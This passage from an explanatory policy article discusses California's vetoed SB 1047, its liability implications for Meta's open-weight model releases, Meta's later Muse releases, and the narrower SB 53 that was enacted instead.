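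Calvin described the opposite case, in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that it can easily exploit unknown software flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin argued that Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, because it could easily have foreseen the modification.

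Under the final text, that release would probably have been unlawful, because Meta would have known about the danger and its only safeguard would have been one that it knew people could remove. Meta might have complied by keeping the weights private and adding controls on access, although Calvin acknowledged that users can also get around the safeguards of closed models. Another possibility, which Mowshowitz mentioned, was to avoid giving the model the dangerous ability. If that worked, Meta could still have published the weights.

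Brookings, which defended the bill against many criticisms, accepted that it would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz considered this a strength. He told Lee that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". He wrote in his guide that this would happen only if the model enabled a catastrophe that an attacker could not have caused by other means, and Meta could not reduce the risk with reasonable care. He argued that a company in that position should change its plans.

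Lee accepted this reasoning for threats to human survival but not for more ordinary dangers. People can turn trucks into bombs, he wrote, but it would be crazy to ban trucks because their makers cannot promise that nobody will do so. A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help defenders fix them, and the defensive uses might be far more valuable. Lee was unsure whether Meta could use those benefits to justify the risk in court. Mowshowitz believed it could, because reasonable care involves weighing risks against benefits. The final text did not list benefits among the factors a court had to consider, but it did not exclude them, so the first court to hear such a case would have had to decide whether they counted.

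## Would Meta have held back its weights anyway?

SB 1047 would probably have made Meta more hesitant to publish the weights of a covered model, especially one with worrying test results, but it is hard to say how much more. Since the veto, Meta has kept several of its strongest models closed without such a law, apparently for commercial reasons.

### The argument from legal caution

Timothy Lee argued in Understanding AI that uncertain liability would have led cautious lawyers to advise Meta against releasing its largest models. His argument doesn't depend on the bill banning anything. If Meta had taken that advice, startups would have lost access to the best open models. Lee feared a market in which open models were much weaker than proprietary ones. Lofgren used similar reasoning to predict that developers would stop releasing open models.

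Andreessen Horowitz also argued that courts might eventually settle what the bill meant, but that the chilling effect would come in the first few years, when the firm thought AI development would matter most. Early uncertainty is a particular problem for open models, because a company that loses a case cannot recall weights it has already published.

Withholding the weights is only one way to be careful, though. In the same letter, the firm predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list "a litany of risks" in their sworn certifications. Lawmakers later dropped the perjury provision behind that prediction, but Meta's lawyers could have given similar advice under the final text, telling the company to run more tests, disclose more, and publish the weights. The change to a reasonable care standard also ruled out some of the interpretations that had worried Lee in July.

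Meta's choice would have depended on how much it valued openness. Nathan Calvin told 80,000 Hours that a company would abandon California only if compliance cost more than the revenue it earned there, and that SB 1047 was not remotely close to that point. This is a good answer to the claim that companies would leave the state, but it doesn't answer Lee well, because Meta would have lost much less by keeping the weights private than by leaving California. It could still have used the model in its own products and sold access to it. It would have given up the indirect benefits of openness, such as improvements by outsiders, but a modest legal risk might have outweighed those. Calvin himself said that the effect on startups that build on other companies' models was a more complex question, and that critics had good-faith objections about it.

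According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), Wiener thought the bill would encourage the original developers to reduce risks without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. Calvin added that startups could keep building on Llama 3.1 405B forever, and he expected the best open model not covered by the bill to improve considerably each year.

Events in 2026 partly support him. That October, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American models announced that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one (Lambert, 2026). Startups therefore had strong open models to build on even while Meta kept its best ones closed. But Lambert also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so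 many developers evidently don't regard the two as interchangeable.

### The European precedent

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its multimodal Llama in the European Union because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Andreessen Horowitz cited this decision, along with a similar one by Apple, as evidence that developers might cut California off too. The headline the firm cited about Apple said only that the company might delay some AI features.

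Calvin replied that the European rules behind such decisions had more to do with antitrust and data privacy. That fits Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time over training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Days after the announcement, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 in Europe too, although the EU had just adopted its AI Act.

Even so, Meta's stated reason was unpredictability, which is what Lee was worried about. The episode is good evidence that Meta will withhold a model when the law is unclear, but weaker evidence that it would stop publishing weights altogether. Meta published the weights of the first multimodal Llamas in September 2024 and used the license to exclude people and companies based in the EU.

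Meta could not have done the same with California. Calvin pointed out that, to escape the bill, Meta would have had to move its headquarters out of the state and stop selling there. He took this as a reason to expect Meta to stay and comply. But it also means that if Meta's lawyers had considered a release too risky, Meta would have had to withhold the weights from everyone.

### What Meta already owed

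Supporters also argued that the bill added little to Meta's existing responsibilities. Calvin said ordinary negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care to prevent harm, including harm caused by a computer. He thought software companies had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post.

Llama's license would not have protected Meta either. A disclaimer in an open-source license binds only people who accept the license. Someone injured by a Llama user's cyberattack has not accepted it and can still sue Meta.

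The interviewer raised a common objection with Calvin, that holding Meta responsible would be like suing an engine manufacturer because a driver hit someone. Calvin thought the comparison was useful, but concluded that the manufacturer may well be liable if its engine design explodes when people misuse the car and it could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 created new liability. It wrote that most software comes with a contract between developer and user, and that California courts often defer to that contract and bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. The firm also pointed to the bill's safety duties, audits, fines and court orders.

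The firm was right that these were new, since negligence law does not let the state fine a developer for lacking a safety protocol. The firm's point about contracts is less convincing, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to Meta, and many would have suffered injuries or property damage. Its case is stronger for purely financial losses, such as those of a business forced to close by a blackout.

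Calvin's argument is also awkward for the bill's supporters. He said that writing the duty into a statute would put it "much more in their face". If companies had been overlooking a duty they already had, the law could have changed what they released by making them notice it, even if it added little to their legal duties.

He further argued that liability suits an uncertain field because a company whose tests find no danger, and whose model does no harm, has nothing to pay for. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill would still cost money and create bad incentives. She was right about open weights, since Meta would have had to decide whether to release them before anyone knew whether the model would do harm.

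### Are some releases worth stopping?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, defended the bill but did not promise that it would allow every open release. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped arrange, he called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms of service, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

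Bengio wrote that, for models much more advanced than those of 2024, complying with SB 1047 would take more than a line in the terms of service forbidding illegal activity. He thought a democratic process, rather than the most reckless or overconfident company, should decide for everyone how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of openness.

His example shows why an open release is a bigger commitment than a closed one, but not what SB 1047 would have prevented, because the bill dealt only with critical harms. The argument also depends on the law stopping the right releases. Lee's lawyers would have advised against publishing because they were unsure how a court would rule, and they might have given the same advice about a fairly safe model as about a dangerous one.

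### What Meta did after the veto

In February 2025, Meta issued its own rules for withholding models, the Frontier AI Framework, which covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model that gave someone significant help toward such a catastrophe unless it could first reduce the risk to a moderate level. It also said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk.

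This resembles SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, except that Meta would judge the risk itself and could rewrite the rules. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Nine months later Meta launched a new family of models called Muse, and kept the weights of the first one private. It has since gone back and forth:

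| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Private |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Public, under a permissive license |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Private at launch |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Public, under a restrictive license |

The reported reasons for closing the weights are mostly commercial. Griffin and Wagner wrote in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (2026) that Llama had underwhelmed Silicon Valley and that Meta then changed direction and hired new researchers. A Korean news report, *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준* (설, 2026), also linked Meta's move toward closed models with Llama's disappointing performance. It interpreted the partial return to openness in August as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and to compete with Chinese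 open models.

Zuckerberg himself gave a political reason for that return. In *The Future is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg), he called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. At the same time, according to the Korean report, Meta planned to let an independent board review its safety standards and decide whether to release models.

The small Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, can run on a personal computer, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Muse Spark Open is a more serious test of Meta's willingness to publish weights, since it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for any one token. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because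 its weights would be public, tested it for the most severe risks, and found that it met the release thresholds in the company's current safety framework.

The extra training seems to have reduced performance only slightly. Lambert thought Muse Spark Open was probably a safety-tuned copy of the earlier Muse Spark 1.2. If so, the training lowered the model's score on a widely used performance index by only one point. In its announcement, Meta invites developers to fine-tune the model but does not mention whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have required Meta to test for that if the bill covered the model.

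The model's training probably used fewer than 10^26 operations. With 42 billion active parameters, the main training run would have had to process about 400 trillion tokens to reach that number, ten times as many as Llama 4 Scout was trained on. However, later training by trial and error could have added a lot of compute.

Meta has not released the weights of its most capable models, however. It offers *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) through its own paid interface, and had not said at launch whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. If SB 1047 had been in force, critics would surely have blamed it for the private weights of Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, but Meta kept them private without the law.

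The bill might still have had an effect, because a company with commercial reasons to keep one model private can also be put off publishing another by legal risk. The bill would have mattered most for a model that was large enough to be covered, that Meta wanted to publish, and whose test results were open to interpretation. No Muse release so far clearly fits that description.

### The law California passed instead

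Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million cost condition. Its full requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes Meta.

These companies have to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, with trade secrets removed, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, rather than the 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

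SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state could fine Meta for releasing a covered model in breach of thresholds that Meta itself sets.

None of the reported reasons for Meta keeping its Muse models closed involves SB 53. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) instead discussed the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". SB 53 also cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, because both did so before it existed.

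Open weights can coexist with a California safety law, SB 53, and supporters of SB 1047 might cite Muse Spark Open as proof. But SB 53 lacks the liability that Lee expected to worry Meta's lawyers.
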